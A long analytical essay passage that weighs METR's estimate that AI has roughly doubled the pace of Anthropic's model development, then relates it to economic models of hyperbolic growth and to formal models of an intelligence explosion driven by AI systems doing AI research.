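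| Old pace, with a jump at Mythos | 13 | 16.5 | 20 |
| Double the old pace from October 2025, without a jump | 14 | 21 | 28 |
| Jump at Mythos, then 1.6 times the old pace | 13 | 18.6 | 24.2 |

A one-time jump and a doubled pace of progress give almost the same score in April, so no one could tell from Mythos alone which had happened. By October, the two scores are 8 points apart.

People outside Anthropic could see only the released models. thezvi accepts that those models alone could support the view that progress took a single step at Mythos, with no other change of pace. METR could add three unreleased models, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. thezvi argues that a single step no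 longer fits the data once these models are included.

Some of the extra data points add little. dprkay notes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new rate. The case against a single step therefore probably rests mainly on the newest models.

Outsiders can now check part of it. In November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, and in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* thezvi identifies it as a variant of Model 3. The early version that METR examined was stronger at AI research than the released one, so the public record may still slightly understate what the company had.

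Anthropic's own estimates rose in the weeks before METR's report. Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.5x or more in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, and at 1.7x in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The rising estimates could mean that progress was still speeding up, but METR's confidence interval is wide enough to include both of Anthropic's figures.

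METR's estimate depends even more on how the benchmarks are analysed than on which models are included. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x across methods of analysis, and falls to 1.4x when models from other companies are included.

Part of the apparent change in slope may be a jump, as with the ECI's break in 2024. To test this, dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph to allow both a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope afterwards. The later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks after Mythos. These figures are closer to Anthropic's earlier estimates than to METR's 1.9x. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5x for much of 2026 and has reached 2x only recently.

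| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5x |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7x |
| METR, with the newest unreleased models | 1.9x |
| METR, range across methods of analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4x |
| dprkay, after allowing a jump at Mythos | 1.6x to 1.7x |

The Opus results also no longer support the idea that only the new, larger family sped up. Without Mythos, dprkay's line rises by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. These rates can't both continue for long, because Opus would overtake the larger models. One possible reason for Opus's faster rise is that Anthropic trained newer Opus models on answers from Mythos, which would let them catch up quickly and then slow down. But Opus 5.5 is already close to the Mythos line, so dprkay considers this only a partial explanation.

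### A late arrival of reasoning models?

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4x across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the 1.4x figure would be misleading.

A third explanation comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024. It attributes that year's break in the industry trend to a speed-up at OpenAI, whose models then led the field. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when they had a break of about the same size, visible on the ordinary ECI. So each company doubled its pace once, at different times, and the industry as a whole is not moving at four times its original pace. On this view, Anthropic's acceleration could simply be the gain from large-scale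 training of reasoning models, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

This is the best of the alternatives to METR's account. It would help to explain the 1.4x figure, because OpenAI's fast progress before October 2025 raises the earlier rate and so shrinks the later speed-up. It also fits METR's view that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It explains the following months less well, because a switch to a new training method should produce only one bend in the trend. A second increase during 2026, if dprkay is right about it, would need another cause. With so few models and such large errors, nobody can be sure that there was a second increase.

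### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. If it is right and the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. If the pace has tripled, it would be 1.4 times.

Nobody can observe that share directly. METR excluded faster compute growth and found interviews and surveys consistent with a doubling due to AI, but other things also changed. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities is growing 1.5x to 2x a year. Of the eleven researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it, so readers can't judge how serious a rival it is.

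Staff at Anthropic report much larger gains than the benchmarks show. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The Indian Express reports 12 as the average, while Infobae reports it as the upper end. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers.

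Even if the staff's answers were accurate, the company's models would not necessarily improve 12 times as fast. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work that progress requires, and the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, took as long as before, the whole job would take about half the time (0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50). The pace of progress would then double. This example shows that a 12-fold gain for individuals is compatible with a doubling for the company, but it does not show that the staff were right.

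There are good reasons to discount people's reports of their own speed. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that participants reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI tools, but only a 1.4x to 2x gain in the value of their work. The two can differ because people can finish more tasks by taking on less valuable ones. Participants estimated the gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026. METR had tentative reasons to think even these figures were too high.

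METR had also criticised Anthropic for using such answers to argue that AI was not yet very capable. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited a staff survey to support its claim that the danger from automated research was very low. METR (2026) replied that the survey provided little evidence either way, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this conclusion on other evidence.

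Code output is a more objective measure, but it is hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR concluded from this figure that coding tools alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before.

If research output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code would double the output. The gain would be smaller if AI writes longer code for the same purpose. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

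### Redactions and other doubts

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it, and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and which findings depended on it, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine them.

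Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster, and that the information is commercially sensitive. The safety argument is reasonable, but it also favours the company's commercial interests, and outsiders can't tell which redactions were made for safety and which for commercial reasons.

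The estimate also depends on the rate of progress between 2023 and 2025, because it is the ratio of the later rate to that one. METR acknowledges that progress in those years may have been unusually slow, or that Anthropic's scores may understate it. If the true earlier rate was 25% higher than the scores indicate, an acceleration of 1.9x becomes about 1.5x.

Another doubt is about the kind of work the AECI measures. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR's finding applies to well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may have sped up less. The index could also understate future progress if automating more research tasks causes further acceleration. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed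 several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the doubt about messy work more concrete, using internal data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable detail, so his findings don't directly contradict METR's estimate, but they are a good reason not to assume that a doubling on the AECI means a doubling in the ability to do research.

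Better tests might help, but testing is not keeping up with the models. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

### A threshold at twice the speed

The difference between 1.7x and 2x matters mainly because Anthropic used a factor of 2 as a reference point in its own risk assessment. Its public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated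 from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97x.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it decided that the model did not trigger its threshold for automated research. thezvi objects that nobody could be confident of that so soon after METR's report. The objection is sound, because an estimate with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 can't show whether the true value is above or below 2.

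McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy. The most useful addition would be each model's training compute, which would help separate the effect of building a bigger model from the effect of better research. But a company worried about helping its competitors has reason to withhold those figures.

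## World output and quantities that speed up each other's growth

If METR is right, much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic came from AI systems that helped build their successors. Economists have studied a similar feedback loop over a much longer period. For most of history, larger populations had more ideas, which led to better technology that fed more people. Economists disagree about whether this loop produced one accelerating process or a few separate changes in the growth rate.

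### The mathematics of mutual growth

Suppose the percentage growth rate of x depends on y, and the percentage growth rate of y depends on x:

dx/dt = k × y × x

dy/dt = k × x × y

If y stays fixed, x grows by the same percentage every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. The same goes for y if x stays fixed. When both can grow, each keeps raising the other's growth rate. The two right-hand sides are identical, so quantities that start equal remain equal, and one equation describes both:

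dx/dt = kx²

Dividing both sides by −x² shows that 1/x falls by k every year. From a starting value of x₀, this gives

x = x₀ ÷ (1 − kx₀t)

If 1/x falls by the same amount each year, it reaches zero after a finite time, and x becomes infinite. That time in years is 1 divided by the initial annual growth rate, so if x starts out growing at 1% a year, it becomes infinite after 100 years.

| Year | 0 | 50 | 75 | 87.5 | 93.75 | 99 |
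|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, when both quantities grow | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 100 |
| Yearly growth rate of x at that moment | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 16% | 100% |
| x, if y stays fixed | 1 | 1.65 | 2.12 | 2.40 | 2.55 | 2.69 |

If world output doubles in 50 years, then in 25, then in 12.5, and so on, the doubling times add up to less than 100 years, however many doublings there are. The curve has no step before year 100, and for the first 50 years it looks much like exponential growth of about 1.4% a year.

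Feedback can also be weaker than this. A more general formula is

growth rate = s × x^B

With B = 0, growth is exponential, and B = 1 gives the example above. Any B above zero leads to infinity after 1 ÷ (B × initial annual growth rate) years. If B is 0.5 and growth starts at 1% a year, the first three doublings take about 59, 41 and 29 years, and infinity is reached in year 200.

### Population and technology

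The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of this kind from two assumptions:

1. Technology limits population. Land is fixed, so income per person falls as population grows, until it is only just high enough to keep the population constant. Better technology raises that limit. If labour earns two-thirds of output and land one-third, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people.
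2. Population drives technology. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and any number of people can use an idea without using it up. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the number of people.

Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself, so dx/dt = kx² again.

Kremer tested this on estimates of world population for 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Population growth was 0.52 percentage points a year faster for each additional billion people. The fitted line passes almost exactly through zero, as the model requires, and it accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

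At the 1960 population of 3.02 billion, that slope implies growth of about 1.6% a year and an infinite population 63 years later, in 2023. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made a similar projection in 1960. They dated the infinite population to Friday, 13 November 2026, apparently as a joke.

Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with one another. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas, which cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World. If people started out equally spread across the land, larger regions had more inventors and should have progressed faster. The table compares his estimates of population density around 1500 with the model's predictions, which he calibrated to match the Old World.

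| Region | Land, million km² | People per km², c. 1500 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, while Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang. On small Flinders Island, which the sea probably cut off about 8,700 years ago, the last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years later. Kremer puts the odds of the two rankings matching by chance at 1 in 120.

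The order supports the model, but the numbers fit less well. The prediction for the Americas is too low by a factor of six, and to match the Old World, Kremer needed a k about six times as large as the one from his population data. Large regions have advantages besides more inventors, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

Kremer calculated that if technology had accelerated by itself, regardless of population size, each doubling of technology would have had to raise its growth rate about eightfold to match the population record. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise by anything close to that.

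Diminishing returns to research, which Bloom and colleagues found in computer chips, don't necessarily prevent a blow-up. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the growth rate in Kremer's model is proportional to population to the power of about two-thirds. Because that exponent is positive, growth still accelerates as long as better technology leads to more people.

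### When higher incomes stopped raising the number of births

In Kremer's simple model, population adjusts immediately, so people never become richer. In reality, populations take time to grow. As technology improved faster and faster, population growth couldn't keep up, and income per person began to rise.

Extra income speeds up population growth when incomes are low, but people tend to have fewer children at higher incomes. Kremer cites several explanations, including longer education and higher wages, which mean parents give up more income when they spend time raising children. Once income passed a certain level, better technology no longer led to faster population growth, which broke the feedback loop without famine or any shortage of land.

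Kremer's line implies that a population of 4.45 billion, the level in 1980, should grow by about 2.3% a year, but it grew by 1.8%. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that the population growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved.

In Kremer's generalised model, technology eventually settles into ordinary exponential growth if population grows at a constant rate and ideas become harder to find. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) uses the same change in births to explain why world output accelerated for 10,000 years while income per person in the richest countries has grown at a constant rate for the last 150. If AI systems could do the inventing, output could again fund more inventors without more births. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

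### One accelerating process or a series of growth modes

World output accelerated along with population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) treats the surplus each person produces beyond subsistence as proportional to population, so the total surplus rises with the square of population. If population follows dx/dt = kx², its square follows the general formula with B = 0.5. Roodman separately analyzed output since 10,000 BC and estimated B at about 0.55.

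Roodman, then an adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, added random shocks to the accelerating curve. In his model, a plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, which changes its later growth. In one of twenty simulated histories, output exploded before 3000 BC, while in others it had not exploded by AD 5000. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulations. When the model starts from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years.

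In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted a series of exponentials to world output. On his reading, the economy grows at a constant rate for a very long time, until a faster mode of growth becomes large enough to dominate. His preferred fit has three modes.

| Mode | Time for output to double | Began to dominate | Doublings of output credited to the mode |
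|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | More than 9.2 |

Hanson combined an old mode x and a new mode y with the formula

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the two add up. A higher a makes the switch sharper, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual. The best fit has an a of 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry, so Hanson's history has two large breaks in slope, but only the change to farming is sharp. His explanation is that farming replaced hunting because they competed for the same land and workers, while industry and farming helped each other.

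Hanson's curve misses the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity in 2004. The comparison isn't fair, because his curve has eight adjustable numbers while a simple hyperbola has two, and neither fit includes Roodman's random shocks.

Roodman's own tests are better evidence for a break. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 fell at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. With later data added, output in 1870 and 1913 was still above the 90th percentile. Three such results in a row are unlikely to be chance, and he concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

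Growth since 1990 has been slower than Roodman's model predicts, and is also a problem for Hanson's. A smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047 should be growing by about 8.5% a year in 2026, and Hanson's industrial mode implies an eventual rate of about 11.6%. According to Fortune (2026), the World Bank forecasts growth of 2.5% for 2026, a year when conflict in the Middle East has raised energy prices. Roodman's updated analysis, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), still gives 2047 as the median date. I put little weight on that date because recent growth is the best-measured part of the record and fits the model worst.

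The two readings partly agree. In Hanson's fit, output doubled 8.9 times during the hunting mode, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times with the arrival of farming. Output doubled another 7.6 times during the farming mode before the growth rate doubled 7.2 times with industry. The growth rate therefore doubled about 0.9 times for each doubling of output, which resembles hyperbolic growth with a B of 0.9, except that the growth rate rises in steps instead of continuously.

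Step changes in growth could also converge on a fixed date. If each growth mode lasts a hundredth as long as the one before, an endless series of modes lasting 7,000 years, 70 years, 8 months and so on would take less than 7,071 years in total. Hanson did not expect an endless series, because growth would soon reach physical limits. But he calculated that if one more transition resembled the earlier ones, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, probably starting within a century.

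Extrapolating from two or three transitions is very speculative, and Hanson's method has a mixed record. Fitted only to data up to 1900, his sum of four exponentials predicted a 35-fold increase in output during the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold increase. The three-mode version, which he preferred, predicted only a 22-fold increase.

### What the early data can support

All of this depends on numbers that nobody recorded at the time. Roodman's figure for output in 10,000 BC is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by an assumed income of $400 each. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures both Kremer and Roodman used, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson also calls the data on foragers and early farmers pretty poor.

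Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, argued that such data can't show whether growth was already accelerating much before the industrial revolution. In his view, Kremer's main regressions showed only that the population growth rate had risen, which was already well known. He also collected radiocarbon studies suggesting that the change to farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions, more like Hanson's modes than a single smooth curve.

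Kremer's own table gives Garfinkel some support. Population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, rising from 4 million to 170 million. From then until 1600 it grew by 0.073% a year, only twice as fast, although there were far more people. Solving dx/dt = kx² for each period gives a k about ten times as large for the earlier period, but k is constant in Kremer's simple model. A smaller B would fit these two periods better.

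In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman replied that rejecting B = 1 is not enough, because any B above zero implies a singularity. He also defended Kremer for testing whether the model's errors were independent, which most writers on the subject had not done. But a standard statistic that is close to 2 for independent errors was only 1.1 in Kremer's main regression, and he suspected a break around 200 BC. Random errors in the population estimates would, if anything, have hidden the pattern, since an undercount makes a small population appear to grow quickly afterwards. Errors from the historians' shared assumptions are harder to rule out.

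Roodman conceded that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that all the episodes may be behind us. Garfinkel did not insist on Hanson's version. He thought the most likely alternative to hyperbolic growth was that growth in each era followed no clear pattern but stayed below some rough upper limit.

His criticism doesn't change the broadest fact, which Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats as undisputed. Growth has been dramatically faster since the industrial revolution than in either of the two earlier phases, and the current phase has been much shorter. The early data are too poor to show whether continuous acceleration or a new growth mode was responsible, or to predict when any future growth explosion would happen.

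### Why an exponential always seems to bend at the present

The technology writer Kevin Kelly objects to talk of a singularity for a different reason. On an ordinary graph, an exponential seems to bend from a long flat stretch to a nearly vertical one. But where the bend appears depends on when the observer draws the graph, so it is not evidence that the present is special.

Suppose a quantity doubles every year, and you graph its last ten years with the latest value at the top. Growth in the final year then takes up half the height of the graph. If you draw the graph again a decade later, it looks the same, although every value is 1,024 times as large.

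In hyperbolic growth, by contrast, the doubling time shrinks. In the earlier example, an observer in year 0 measures growth of 1% a year and calculates that 100 years remain. In year 50, another measures 2% and calculates that 50 years remain. A third measures 4% in year 75 and calculates that 25 years remain. All three calculations give year 100, so the date doesn't depend on when growth is measured. Unlike an exponential, the curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale.

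Shrinking doubling times are a reason to suspect hyperbolic growth, but a few of them don't prove it, because a single break in slope also shortens the doubling time, and growth may then continue steadily at the new pace. A reader also objected to Kelly that the rules by which people coordinate could change abruptly even while growth stays smoothly exponential. Kelly agreed, and said such a transition might come long before any singularity. It would be a threshold effect, and we can't learn anything about it from the growth rate alone.

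### Mathematical and effective singularities

No real quantity becomes infinite. Roodman points out that the equations assume inventions arrive in infinitely many tiny steps and spread around the world instantly, whereas real inventions take time to adopt. He illustrates this with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output in the first generation. Each input then grows by the amount of output, so all four double. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units.

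| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units of each input | 1 | 2 | 6 | 42 |
| Output | 1 | 4 | 36 | 1,764 |
| Output if technology stays at 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Roodman's example stops at 36, and the fourth generation follows from the same rule. Output stays finite however long the process continues, because only a finite number of generations can pass. Limits can also end the growth much earlier. When Roodman added to his model natural resources that the economy uses up faster than they recover, output exploded and then collapsed. He takes the good fit of accelerating models as a sign that the human system is unstable, not that growth is bound to continue.

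Even if a quantity can't become infinite, its growth could still lead to an effective singularity, in which change stays finite and continuous but becomes too fast for people and institutions to forecast or follow. In the example that starts at 1%, suppose growth can't exceed 30% a year. The quantity reaches that limit after about 97 years, when it is 30 times its original size, and then grows another thirtyfold in about 11 years. Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year. At that rate, the world economy would become more than a hundred times larger in 18 years.

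A singularity of this kind has no exact date, because it depends on how quickly people can adapt as well as on the growth rate. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, “The Singularity Is in Our Past”* (2017), the economist Brad DeLong discusses the idea that one has already happened. He writes that even in the oldest professions, the pattern of working life has become almost unrecognisable since 1750.

I think the industrial revolution meets only half of the definition. Nobody in 1750 could have forecast the world of 2010, but the change took 260 years, and steam power took more than a century to have much effect on British growth. People had several generations to build schools, unions and regulators in response. A change of similar size within one generation would leave little time for that, even if it involved no sudden jumps.

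## AI systems that do AI research

The feedback loop between population and technology broke when people with higher incomes stopped having more children. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described a feedback loop that doesn't require more people. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, notes that his argument depends on each new machine building a better one.

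An intelligence explosion depends on how much each round of improvement adds and how long each round takes. Even if every machine built a better successor, progress could slow down if the improvements became smaller or took longer to find. These are now practical questions because the loop has started without an ultraintelligent machine. AI systems already help to write their successors' code and find better training methods, while people still direct the research.

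### Software, chip design and chip production

*How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a rough research note for Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development.

| Loop | What AI would improve | Main delay | Possible speed-up at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, training data and ways of using a finished model | About 3 months to train a leading model | 2x to 20x |
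| Chip technology | The design of chips and of the processes that make them | Many months to adapt factories and make a stock of new chips | 2x to 14x from better chip design |
| Chip production | The number of chips that factories make | Years to build a factory | Probably the smallest |

Davidson and colleagues expect automation to have the most sudden effect on software, because software work takes place entirely on computers, its tasks are less varied than those in other fields, and plenty of data about them already exists. In early 2025 only a few hundred people at the leading companies did this work. Once AI could do their jobs, the companies could quickly run the equivalent of millions of such workers. Progress would speed up by far less than the workforce grew, because experiments and training runs would still take time. The estimated speedup of 2x to 20x is very speculative.

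The figures for chip technology come from interviews with people who know chip design. They thought an AI system designing chips 100 times as fast as humans might make hardware progress 2 to 4 times as fast. Reaching a perfect design within two years might make it 4 to 14 times as fast. Chip production would gain least at first, partly because companies can already get more computing power for training by giving it a larger share of existing chips. They need more factories only when that share can't rise further.

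Davidson and colleagues therefore expect several gradual handovers from people to AI instead of a single switch. They propose dating each handover by comparing the effects of extra AI and human labour. It begins when 1% more AI labour speeds up progress a tenth as much as 1% more human labour, and ends when the effect is nine-tenths as large. A handover could take anywhere from months to decades. But a gradual handover in one loop could cause a sudden one in another. If the software loop greatly improved AI first, those systems could automate chip work soon afterwards and shorten some of its delays.

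METR estimated in November that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which would already put the company near the bottom of the software range. But the Indian Express reports that people still control the research and use the models mainly as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

### The condition for acceleration

Forethought's condition for the software loop is that each doubling of research input must yield more than one doubling of software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given stock of chips can do. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, which doubles research input. If that input leads to more than one further doubling of efficiency, progress speeds up, and if it leads to less than one, progress slows down.

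*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* starts from a standard formula for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is higher if ideas become harder to find more quickly. For A to grow at a steady percentage rate, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so each doubling of research labour supports λ/β doublings of software efficiency.

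When AI systems do the research, L equals the available computing power, C, multiplied by A. The formula becomes

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this has the same form as the equations for accelerating population and output. Growth accelerates if λ/β is above 1. The table shows a made-up case on each side of that threshold. In both cases, the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold |
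|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| β | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Software doublings per doubling of research input | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.1 months | 14.3 months |
| Third doubling | 8.5 months | 17.0 months |
| Fourth doubling | 7.1 months | 20.2 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.0 months | 24.0 months |

In the first case, software becomes 32 times as efficient in about three years and eight months, and the formula reaches infinity after a little over six years. In the second case, the same gain takes more than seven years, and each further doubling takes longer than the last.

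Feedback below the threshold still makes a large difference. With a fixed number of human researchers and the same β of 0.75, each doubling would take 68% longer than the last, compared with 19% longer when AI does the research. A company could therefore get a lot of help from its own models without starting an explosion.

The formula describes growth in the number of AI workers but not in their intelligence. AI systems could also do research that makes them more intelligent, and the fastest path would presumably combine both. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore treats the efficiency model as something of a lower bound on how fast progress could be.

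### Why the time around the loop matters

The formula also treats improvement as continuous, although a better AI system becomes available only after a round of research and training. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of this round the generation time. In the following made-up example, capability starts at 2 and increases only at the end of a round.

| | 12 months | 18 months | 21 months | 24 months | 36 months | 48 months |
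|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every round takes 12 months and doubles capability | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Every round takes 12 months and squares capability | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |
| Every round doubles capability, and its length halves each time until it reaches 3 months | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 512 | 8,192 |
| Every round doubles capability, and its length halves each time without limit | 4 | 8 | 16 | Infinite | – | – |

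The first row shows ordinary exponential growth. Capability in the second row eventually overtakes any exponential but never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date. Capability in the last row becomes infinite after 24 months, because infinitely many rounds fit into that time (12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24).

Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without diverging. It can diverge only if the time around the loop shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the nth round lasted 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the rounds' total length would grow without limit, and capability would stay finite at every date. The size of each improvement matters much less, because if the rounds shrink fast enough, even adding the same small amount every time would lead to infinity.

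In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case like the one in the last row. Suppose AI systems take over the work of doubling computer speeds, and the first doubling takes two years. The systems then run twice as fast, so they finish the second doubling in one year and the third in six months. If this pattern continued, computer speed would become infinite after four years.

In practice, each generation of AI almost certainly needs some minimum time to produce the next. Developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines can take decades, better training methods take months, and changes to the software around a model can take seconds. The fastest changes affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they would probably stop yielding improvements quickly if nothing else changed.

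In the third row, where rounds have a minimum length, growth speeds up as the rounds get shorter. Once they reach the minimum, capability doubles every three months, which is 16-fold growth a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a similar sequence as plausible. Progress would start at the pace of human research, accelerate to a much faster steady pace, and eventually level off as it approached some limit.

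A rising growth rate is weak evidence that a singularity is coming. If a measure of intelligence grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, the measure would eventually outgrow any exponential but never become infinite. Generation times would be better evidence, and the paper suggests requiring AI companies to report them.

Some measures can also become infinite for trivial reasons. METR's time horizon would be infinite for a model that never failed at the kinds of tasks in the test, even if the model lacked creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

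The length of each round of feedback also affects whether progress looks like a step. When a microphone picks up sound from a loudspeaker 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, which listeners often don't notice. Rounds of AI development last months, so people would notice each step. A stronger feedback loop could make each release a larger improvement on the one before, even if research inside the company advanced smoothly.

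A finite explosion could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress at the earlier pace.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) compared the condition for acceleration with real data. They call acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would speed up without growth in human staff, training compute or other outside inputs. They point out that Good's conclusion may fail if ideas become harder to find or the loop meets a bottleneck.

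The basic model used by Cunningham and colleagues contains two feedback effects. First, past discoveries can directly make the next ones easier or harder. Second, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps to improve algorithms. They measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in the pace of discovery that follows from a 1% improvement in algorithms. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the two elasticities add up to more than 1. In the earlier example, they add up to 1.25 (0.5 + 0.75) in the case above the threshold and 0.75 (0.25 + 0.5) in the case below it.

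Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each additional ECI point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual gain per point since the launch of coding agents (AI systems that write and test programs with little supervision) is about 9%. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, a gain of 15% per point would make research about eight times as productive every year, compared with about 3.6 times for a gain of 9%. The requirement is so high because AI would have to replace the contribution of growing budgets and staff and also compensate for ideas becoming harder to find.

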